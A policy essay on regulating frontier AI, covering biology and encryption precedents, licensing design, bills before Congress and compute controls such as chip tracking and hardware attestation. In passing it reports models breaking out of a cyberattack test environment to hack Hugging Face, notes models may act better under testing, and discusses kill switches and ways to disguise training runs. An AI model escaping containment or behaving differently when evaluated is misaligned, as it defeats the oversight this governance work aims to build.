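Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with it, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. No law required anyone to comply, but researchers generally did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

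The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were binding on institutions that took NIH money. Companies could ignore them but mostly followed them. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none of them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed a binding ordinance in 1977.

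Losing a grant was a real threat. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Italy and Israel without the approval he needed at home, and the NIH took away some of his funding. By then the NIH was already relaxing the guidelines, because the feared accidents had not happened. It is hard to tell whether the precautions prevented them or the danger was small all along.

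The gain-of-function research that worries people gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In 2011 two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

The government had more success controlling research through funding. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It only asked privately funded laboratories to join the pause. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects one by one before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another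 suspension of federal funding, pending a new policy.

Both measures restricted liberty very little. Scientists could still say what they liked, and nobody went to prison for an experiment. But AI developers do not depend on federal grants, so the government would need something else to withhold. The biologists of 1974 also had much less to lose than AI developers do, since Genentech, the company that made recombinant DNA into a business, was not founded until 1976.

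### Exceptions to the pattern

Export controls on encryption are the clearest example of governments controlling information. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, even though encryption is essentially mathematics. For much of that time, governments were almost the only customers. Later, most people who used encryption got it in finished products from companies that needed foreign sales. The government lost control when volunteers in many countries began writing encryption software and giving it away. Closed AI models are still at the earlier stage, because a few companies sell access to them, but anyone can already download open-weight models.

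Medicines are another partial exception. A company usually publishes the formula of a new drug in a patent, but it is still difficult to manufacture the drug and sell it through doctors and pharmacies without anyone noticing.

A technology isn't controllable just because it depends on a physical object, either. The Clipper chip came from a single supplier but failed because people could use other encryption. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of people who grow their own cannabis. A cannabis plant is as physical as a uranium mine, but it is harder to control because anyone can grow one at home.

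Recombinant DNA fits the pattern only if money counts as a scarce input. The techniques were public and fairly cheap. Biologists followed the rules because they needed grants and their colleagues' respect, and probably also because biologists had proposed the rules.

It may be more accurate to say that control lasts when the people who could do something dangerous keep needing something they can get only from the state or a few suppliers. Companies that train frontier models are in this position because they constantly need more chips. Someone who has already downloaded a model's weights needs only a computer that can run it. The number of people matters too, but these cases don't show how much each factor contributes, because actors who depend on a scarce input also tend to be few.

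Domestic controls did not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Atomic Energy Act, and Mark and Scher count nine nuclear-armed states today. They add that there have been no widely publicised reports of anyone other than a state having one.

The cases also bear on Matthew Barnett's worry that temporary restrictions become permanent. The biology rules loosened within a few years, but a law on secret inventions did not. In 1951 Congress let officials keep patent applications secret until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman had declared the previous year. The House Committee on Government Operations found that this stopgap lasted until 1979, with between 4,100 and 6,200 orders in force for most of that time. Biologists knew exactly what the rules prohibited and pressed to get back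 to work, but the secrecy orders were mostly invisible to the public, and by 1980 no court had reviewed whether one was justified.

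## How would licensing of frontier AI work?

Licensing would make AI developers wait for official approval, as drug companies do. This reverses the usual rule that a company can sell a product until someone shows that it should stop.

Licensing was a popular idea for AI in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for it, and OpenAI openly supported it at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Legislators later moved towards milder laws that require developers to write and publish safety plans. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act brought licensing back to Congress in December 2026, when the government was already approving models informally.

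### From application to revocation

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence. The simplest trigger is training compute, because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a trigger might look, although it is not a licensing law. As introduced in July, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a ninth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. Compute the developer uses for later modifications counts towards the total.

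Compute becomes a worse guide to danger as training gets more efficient, but the July bill would let officials raise the threshold and not lower it. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Legislators could instead define covered models by capability, such as whether a model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. That is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, using compute as a first approximation. A third possible trigger is the developer's size. This is easy to check from company accounts, but it could miss a small firm that modifies somebody else's model in a dangerous way.

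The developer then applies, probably with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. For biological weapons, the developer might argue that its model contains too little information to help an amateur. If the model contains enough, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from getting that information, and show what happened when outside experts tried to defeat them. The regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

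Someone also has to repeat or check the tests. A 2025 bill, which LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises, would require developers to hand over whatever the government asked for, including model weights and training data. Officials would run classified tests and try at least as hard as real attackers to break the safeguards. This takes many skilled staff. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell mention that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the responsible agency can keep up with new releases.

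The regulator needs a standard for approving models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A licensing law could borrow this test. The regulator could also approve a model on condition that the developer adds safeguards or limits who may use it.

The law could treat a license application as approved if the regulator does not answer by a deadline, as American drug law did until 1962. This would prevent an understaffed AI office from holding up every release, but it would also let through models the office had not examined.

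A licensing system fails one of the five tests for liberal measures unless a rejected developer can appeal to an independent body. The outcome can also depend on who has the burden of proof. In a typical licensing system, the applicant has to show that the product is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify an order to stop a model. If nobody can prove a model either safe or dangerous, it could go ahead under the FRONTIER Act but not under typical licensing.

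Anderljung and colleagues would repeat a model's risk assessment after approval when important new information appears, because users find new abilities in old models and developers add tools that make them more capable. The precedent from drug regulation is not encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the manufacturers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

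If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. For an open-weight model, it stops the developer from distributing more copies but doesn't affect the copies people already have, so the regulator has to judge the model correctly before its release.

### Training, internal use or release

The state could require approval before training, before a developer's own staff use a model, or before release.

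| Gate | What the regulator could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security against theft, the developer's plans, results from earlier models | The new model has abilities that nobody predicted |
| Before internal use | The trained model and the limits on what it can reach | The model causes harm during training or testing |
| Before release | The finished model with its safeguards | Someone steals the model, or it causes harm inside the company, before the developer applies |

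Approval before release is the most familiar arrangement, and it gives the regulator the most evidence. But it isn't enough on its own, because an unreleased model can still cause harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model and use them.

Models can also be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks when they broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the models was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the accident.

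Anderljung and colleagues give two precedents for control before deployment. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights. People who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. A licence to train a model could similarly require protection against theft, a register of accidents and a risk assessment before each large training run.

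A regulator deciding whether to license training has to judge a model that does not exist yet. It can check whether the laboratory is secure, but it has to guess what the model will be able to do. Refusing a licence also prevents researchers from finding out whether the regulator's concerns were justified. It seems reasonable to concentrate on security and containment before training, and leave most questions about misuse until there is a model to test.

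Controls on internal use would cover the period between a model's training and its release, but internal use is hard to define. Developers test a model by using it, and they may have it write code for the next model within days. Requiring a new application for each new use would halt research. It would be much less burdensome to require a single approval before staff connect a model to the internet or to the company's main computer systems.

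### The case for licensing

Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, based their argument on three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. It is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available. And capabilities spread quickly, because people steal, copy or reproduce models.

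If that is right, punishment comes too late. Fines and lawsuits also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one. A licence applies before the harm occurs and does not depend on the company's ability to pay.

The 2023 paper argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. According to the paper, the models that existed then did not meet that condition. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that the condition is now easier to meet, at least for cyberattacks, though the attack was far from a catastrophe.

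Cole Salvador's 2024 report *Certified Safe* turned the idea into a fuller design, which would cover only the largest projects. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, and officials would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador expected five main difficulties: developers who deploy without permission, deciding what a model must demonstrate, making experiments on models reliable, letting safe models leave the process early, and keeping the overall burden down. Early exit is particularly important because most models that enter the system may be harmless.

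### Where AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell find that several of the conditions that make licensing work for medicines do not hold for frontier AI, though they do not oppose licensing on principle.

A drug's molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but an AI model can change after approval. Customers can retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools, and either can change how dangerous it is. The regulator therefore has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. If every modification counts, the regulator will get more applications than it can handle, but if none do, a developer can get a weak version approved and improve it later. Evidence is also harder to combine for a model than for a drug, because patients take the same pill while users may have many different versions of the model.

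Testing is a more serious problem, because nobody has a full list of the harms to test for or knows how likely each one is. Outside experts can try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly look for behaviour they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

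Besides insurers, drug regulation relies on doctors, who control who gets a medicine, and on reports of side effects. AI has little like this. A dangerous model in a country without licensing could also affect everyone else, so AI licensing would depend more on foreign cooperation than drug approval does.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective licensing may not exist yet, but could develop. They describe how American drug law grew in stages. In 1906 the government could only remove bad medicines from sale. It began requiring approval before sale decades later, after better statistics and experiments had made this practical. AI regulators might similarly begin with registration and accident reports, and learn from them what to test for. Drug regulators learned from disasters that killed about a hundred people at a time, but the worst AI accidents may be hard to recover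 from, a weakness in the plan that Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge.

Some critics object to licensing on political grounds more than scientific ones. The regulator would have to hire people from the companies it regulates and rely on those companies for information, and its staff would go back to work for them. It might then start to share their view of what is safe, which political scientists call capture. Licensing could also hurt small developers more than large ones. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute could easily afford 50 people to prepare applications, but paying them would bankrupt many start-ups. Some AI companies were themselves asking for licences, which made people who already distrusted them more suspicious.

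Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggest subsidies for smaller applicants and waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry. A high compute threshold may help more, since a start-up that can't afford 10²⁶ operations would not need a licence. Such a threshold would not help the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

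The hardest objection to answer may be that licensing would be too slow. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models on sale. The FDA aims to review ordinary drugs within ten months. If American developers had to wait that long after finishing each model, people could download an equally capable Chinese model long before the American one came out, unless Chinese developers depend on American releases for their own progress. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks or begin its review during training. It would also have to update its tests often, although legislators and agencies usually take years to revise their rules.

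### How strict should the regulator be?

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous model or by delaying a safe one. Stricter review makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so the best policy depends on how bad each error is.

Suppose that developers submit 100 models, of which two are dangerous, and that nobody knows which two. Delaying a safe model costs society $2 billion in lost benefits. Approving a dangerous one causes harm of *H*. If the review catches a share *c* of the dangerous models and delays a share *d* of the safe ones, the expected cost is

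2 × (1 − *c*) × *H* + 98 × *d* × $2 billion

The table compares four levels of strictness. All the percentages are invented. Costs are in billions of dollars.

| Review | Dangerous models caught | Safe models delayed | *H* = 1 | *H* = 20 | *H* = 100 | *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Light | 50% | 5% | 11 | 30 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Standard | 80% | 20% | 40 | 47 | 79 | 439 |
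| Severe | 95% | 60% | 118 | 120 | 128 | 218 |

If a dangerous model does $1 billion of harm, having no review is cheapest. Light review is cheapest at $20 billion, standard review at $100 billion, and severe review at $1 trillion. The cheapest option changes at about $10 billion, $49 billion and $261 billion. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic accident is $1 billion in property damage, with a separate criterion for deaths and serious injuries. On these numbers, accidents that do about $1 billion of harm would not justify licensing, but the worst ones would.

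The share of models that are dangerous matters as much as the size of the harm they could do. If one model in 500 were dangerous instead of one in 50, the harm would have to be about ten times as large to justify equally strict licensing. People who work on AI disagree about both numbers by much more than a factor of ten, which explains why sensible people can find the same licensing proposal either reckless or oppressive.

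Better tests would help whichever side is right. If standard review could catch 95% of dangerous models while still delaying only 20% of safe ones, the cost at *H* = $100 billion would fall from $79 billion to $49 billion, a larger reduction than any change in strictness from the standard level could achieve.

The example leaves out some important factors. Developers respond to a strict regulator by testing more and dropping doubtful products before they apply, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, so the share of dangerous models should fall. But blocking a model achieves less if a foreign developer soon releases a similar one. Averaging costs over 100 models also makes little sense if a single accident could be so bad that no more models would follow. Officials, meanwhile, have more reason to fear approving a dangerous model than delaying a safe one, because everyone would hear about a disaster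 but few people would learn what they lost from a delay.

### Regulating the company, or letting private certifiers do it

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose putting duties on the developer instead of the model. If officials oversee a company's security, testing and management as a whole, they do not need to decide whether each modified model counts as new, and they can also cover the company's internal use of its models. Governments already regulate banks this way, requiring a licence to operate but not permission for each loan.

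Company-level rules avoid much of the delay that licensing causes, but they lose its main advantage, which is that an official checks each model before release. Without that check, even a well-run company might release a dangerous model by mistake. A government could combine the two approaches by supervising companies continuously and requiring approval only for models that cross a capability threshold.

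Dean Ball, one of the two authors, had proposed a different system earlier in 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private organisations that certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Private certifiers could probably pay experts more than a government agency can, and change their methods faster. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work, unlike perfect rules that are frozen in place. But competition could favour the most lenient verifier. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks whose products they rated, and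 they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this. Verifiers would need a government licence and would have to prove they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it works only if failures are discovered before they do great damage.

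The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is worth building for roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. It also thinks a developer's other duties would have no force unless it were liable for severe harm, without blanket protection from lawsuits. Ball's scheme would give developers some protection, but only from lawsuits over misuse by customers, so OpenAI could still have been sued over an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Such misuse includes some of the worst cases, however, such as a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon.

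### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed nearly every version of these ideas. None was law.

| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (2025) | Developer must take part in federal tests | Fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer publishes a report on the model | Temporary emergency orders |
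| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Shutdown orders in emergencies |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Government can block unsafe releases |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | Government evaluators work inside companies | Emergency halts, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
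| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Government can refuse approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition of covered systems | Prohibition, and a pause in advanced development |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), is a full licensing law. S. 2938 comes close, because it would bar developers from deploying a model without joining the government's testing programme. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said that the law should require all of them to have monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Monitors who had watched a model's development could reduce delay by shortening the final review.

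The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing and then go to court.

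The drafting is careful when judged against the five tests. The power rests on a published law, courts can review it, and every order expires. The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not have used informal pressure or another statute instead. The drawback of these protections is that the government would often have to act on a risk it had only just discovered.

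The July text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. It grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Foundation for American Innovation says drew substantial criticism for overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills in December (the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act) would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

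A separate Senate draft would still override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes negotiations among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care and a government power to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would test the models.

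The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

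Its most unusual provision would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that developers might one day need to avoid large jumps in capability between successive models. Smaller steps would help testers find problems while they are still manageable. But officials would need a reliable measure of capability, and developers would have a reason to make their models look weaker than they are.

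Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules, but if training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest training runs will use about nine times as much compute by then. If Congress lets the emergency powers start earlier, they could be all the government has in the meantime.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with a narrower problem. It would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, Roll Call reported. A company without a working switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million. The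 smaller fine is less than 2% of the roughly $109 million a day that Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure, so a company in a close race might simply pay it. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, but it would also make wilful violations crimes, and the threat of prison may deter executives more than a fine.

The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, an article in the magazine Reason argued that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

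This is a serious objection to any ban that works by listing traits. A ban on precursors has to apply before superintelligence exists, so lawmakers have to describe the abilities that come shortly before it, and today's models already have many abilities that people once expected only from far more advanced systems. If the list is too broad, prosecutors can choose which ordinary products to treat as crimes, and the law hardly works as a general rule. If it is too narrow, developers can build something equally dangerous that lacks one of the listed traits. A compute threshold would be clearer, since inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, but it would miss a dangerous system trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

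## How would control of computing power work, and whom would it watch?

A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on what a model can do, because officials can count chips before anyone trains the model. It also intrudes less on private life than most other strict controls, as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips. This advantage may not last, because each year a developer needs fewer chips to reach a given capability, so a government that wants to keep the capability rare has to watch more people.

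### Why compute?

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is the easiest input to govern:

- It is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power.
- It is excludable, which means that suppliers can keep it from people. A company can refuse to deliver a chip, but it can't take back an algorithm it has published.
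- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform.
- Few firms make it. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC relies on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI.

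Using a model takes far less hardware than training it. Peter Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. This is why Sastry and colleagues think rules on use could not prevent the worst harms on their own. If someone stole or published a model, officials would have to find a few chips that could be almost anywhere.

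### What the state would see

The proposed instruments differ a lot in how much they tell the government, and about whom.

| Instrument | Who is watched | What the state receives | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers planning large training runs | The developer's own figure for total FLOP | An independent way to check the figure |
| Cluster reporting | Owners of very large data centres | Location and total computing power | Any knowledge of what the chips are doing |
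| Customer identification | People and firms that rent a lot of compute | Names, owners, stated purpose, perhaps chip-hours | A way to add up one customer's use across several providers |
| Chip registry | Everyone who buys or resells an AI chip | Who holds each chip | Secure identifiers, and records of chips already sold |
| Location check | Holders of AI chips | Roughly where each chip is | Strong protection against tampering |
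| Hardware that attests to its use | Operators of data centres | Signed statements, such as the FLOP used in a training run | A version that works securely across thousands of chips |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers in the United States to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required owners to report clusters, or groups of linked chips, that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under twelve days, so one about a ninth of the size could finish it in 100 days without its owner having to report the cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

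In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that the American order at least proved that officials can administer reporting by developers. But neither the order nor its European and British counterparts included an independent technical way to check what developers reported. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could already inspect data centres, monitor their power consumption and collect cloud providers' records, but most of the hardware that would catch someone determined to cheat needs years of research.

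Customer identification matters because most AI development takes place on rented chips. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, they would also warn the authorities when a customer's total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Software can also guess what kind of job is running, and in one test it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two 2026 studies that tested similar software against operators who tried to hide training. Detection stayed high against most disguises, but in one of the studies it fell to 43% against a method that the software had not learned to recognise.

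Requiring the provider to keep records on customers whom nobody suspects of anything is a borderline case under the fourth test for liberal measures, which rules out monitoring people without specific grounds. If the duty starts at thousands of chips, nearly all of those customers are companies, and the rule resembles bank identity checks. A threshold of a dozen chips would also cover university laboratories and some individuals.

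*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how light rules could become stricter in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. Data centres would move from basic reports to detailed but anonymised usage reports, and later to inspections. A company that refused to take part could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. Building the system gradually is practical, but a registry that Congress approved as harmless record-keeping could later support much heavier control.

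To check a chip's location, a server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Officials would learn which part of the world a chip was in, but not what it was doing.

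Congress was considering such checks for exported chips in late 2026, as part of the annual defence bill. Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require some way to verify where exported chips are. The Commerce Department could choose methods such as location signals or "periodic" audits, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the auditors arrived. The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him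 the company could meet them.

### Chips that report on themselves

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal whether someone is using them for a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early design for finding out without reading a company's secrets:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
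2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it, in the form of a digital fingerprint. The two sides then check that repeating the training would give the same weights, using computers they both trust.
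4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can keep a secret stock of chips out of the sample.

Inspectors need to examine only a modest sample of a company's chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that took part.

Shavit deliberately left personal computers out of his proposal. He accepted that people can do serious harm with small models or stolen copies of large ones, but wrote that using hardware to enforce rules against this would mean policing how citizens use their own machines. He considered that "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

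Later designs rely more on special hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all data entering or leaving the chip. This processor signs statements about what the chip has done. An attempt to open the enclosure erases the secret keys needed for signing and can also destroy the AI chip. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how to count FLOP across many chips. Developers could prove they had obeyed a compute limit without revealing how they built the model.

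The designers sensibly want the rules on the second processor to be updateable, because AI changes quickly. But a processor that counts operations this year could be updated to check for forbidden training data next year. The law would therefore have to limit what officials may ask the hardware to prove. Otherwise, officials could weaken the privacy protection whenever they wanted.

Kimpson tested a much simpler device, a sensor outside the chip that measures the electric current the chip draws. After learning from recordings of the current during permitted work, the system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model instead. The result is encouraging because such a sensor would not need a new kind of chip. However, the experiment covered only one chip running a small model in a laboratory, and the method works only if the recordings of permitted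 work are complete and genuine.

Special hardware will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that another four years would pass before enough of the world's chips had it. If the firms started now, governments would have a good way to check large training runs between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Sastry and colleagues also recognise that compute controls could expose private information, leak trade secrets and concentrate power. They suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting privacy through technical means, and regularly reviewing which chips need control. They would use compute controls only for dangers that justify acting before any harm occurs, and only with legal safeguards. A law that followed this advice would pass most of the five tests. The advice to exempt small-scale computing is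 the hardest to follow, because the scale at which computing becomes dangerous keeps changing.

### How quickly would a threshold wear out?

Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

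At $40,000 each, the 29,000 chips would cost about $1.2 billion, which very few organisations could afford. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same capability takes 29,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. According to a standard estimate from 2024, *g* is about three. A developer would then need about 1,070 chips ($43 million) after three years and 120 chips ($4.8 million) after five.

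Recent estimates vary widely, and several are much higher. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, now thinks that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives an 80% confidence range of 2 to 50 times a year and adds that his answer might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about ten, but calls its method "quite unreliable".

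The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports an international halt to dangerous AI development, published a higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about twentyfold a year, with a range of 2 to 200 times. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a gain of only 2.1-fold a year.

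To see what this means for surveillance, suppose that 30 organisations can now assemble 29,000 chips, and that halving the number of chips needed doubles the number of organisations that can assemble them. Both assumptions are rough guesses, though the sizes of companies and fortunes follow a pattern similar to the second.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after 3 years | Chips needed after 5 years | Owners to watch after 3 years | Owners to watch after 5 years |
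|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 3,100 | 710 | 280 | 1,200 |
| 3× | 1,070 | 120 | 810 | 7,300 |
| 10× | 29 | 1, for 29 days | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 20× | 4 | 1, for 22 hours | 240,000 | 96 million |

At the slowest rate, a regulator would have about 1,200 organisations to watch after five years, which seems manageable. At Ho's rate, it would have 30,000 to watch after three years and the general public after five. Better and cheaper chips would make the number grow even faster. The special hardware would take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread, which is too late to help.

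The middle of the table may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's post suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including data that stronger models produced. If a government stopped anyone from training stronger models, latecomers would have nothing new to copy from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that 88% of the gains it measured depend on scale, meaning they are larger for people with a lot of compute. If so, someone with 29 chips would benefit much less from a new method than a company with 29,000. But the researchers extrapolated this result from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large, so relying on it would be risky.

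The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will soon cover many models that are well behind the frontier. Models with dangerous abilities will also start to fall below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the models behind the frontier but miss more of the dangerous ones. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models but also cover more that are behind the frontier, and bring in smaller and smaller developers.

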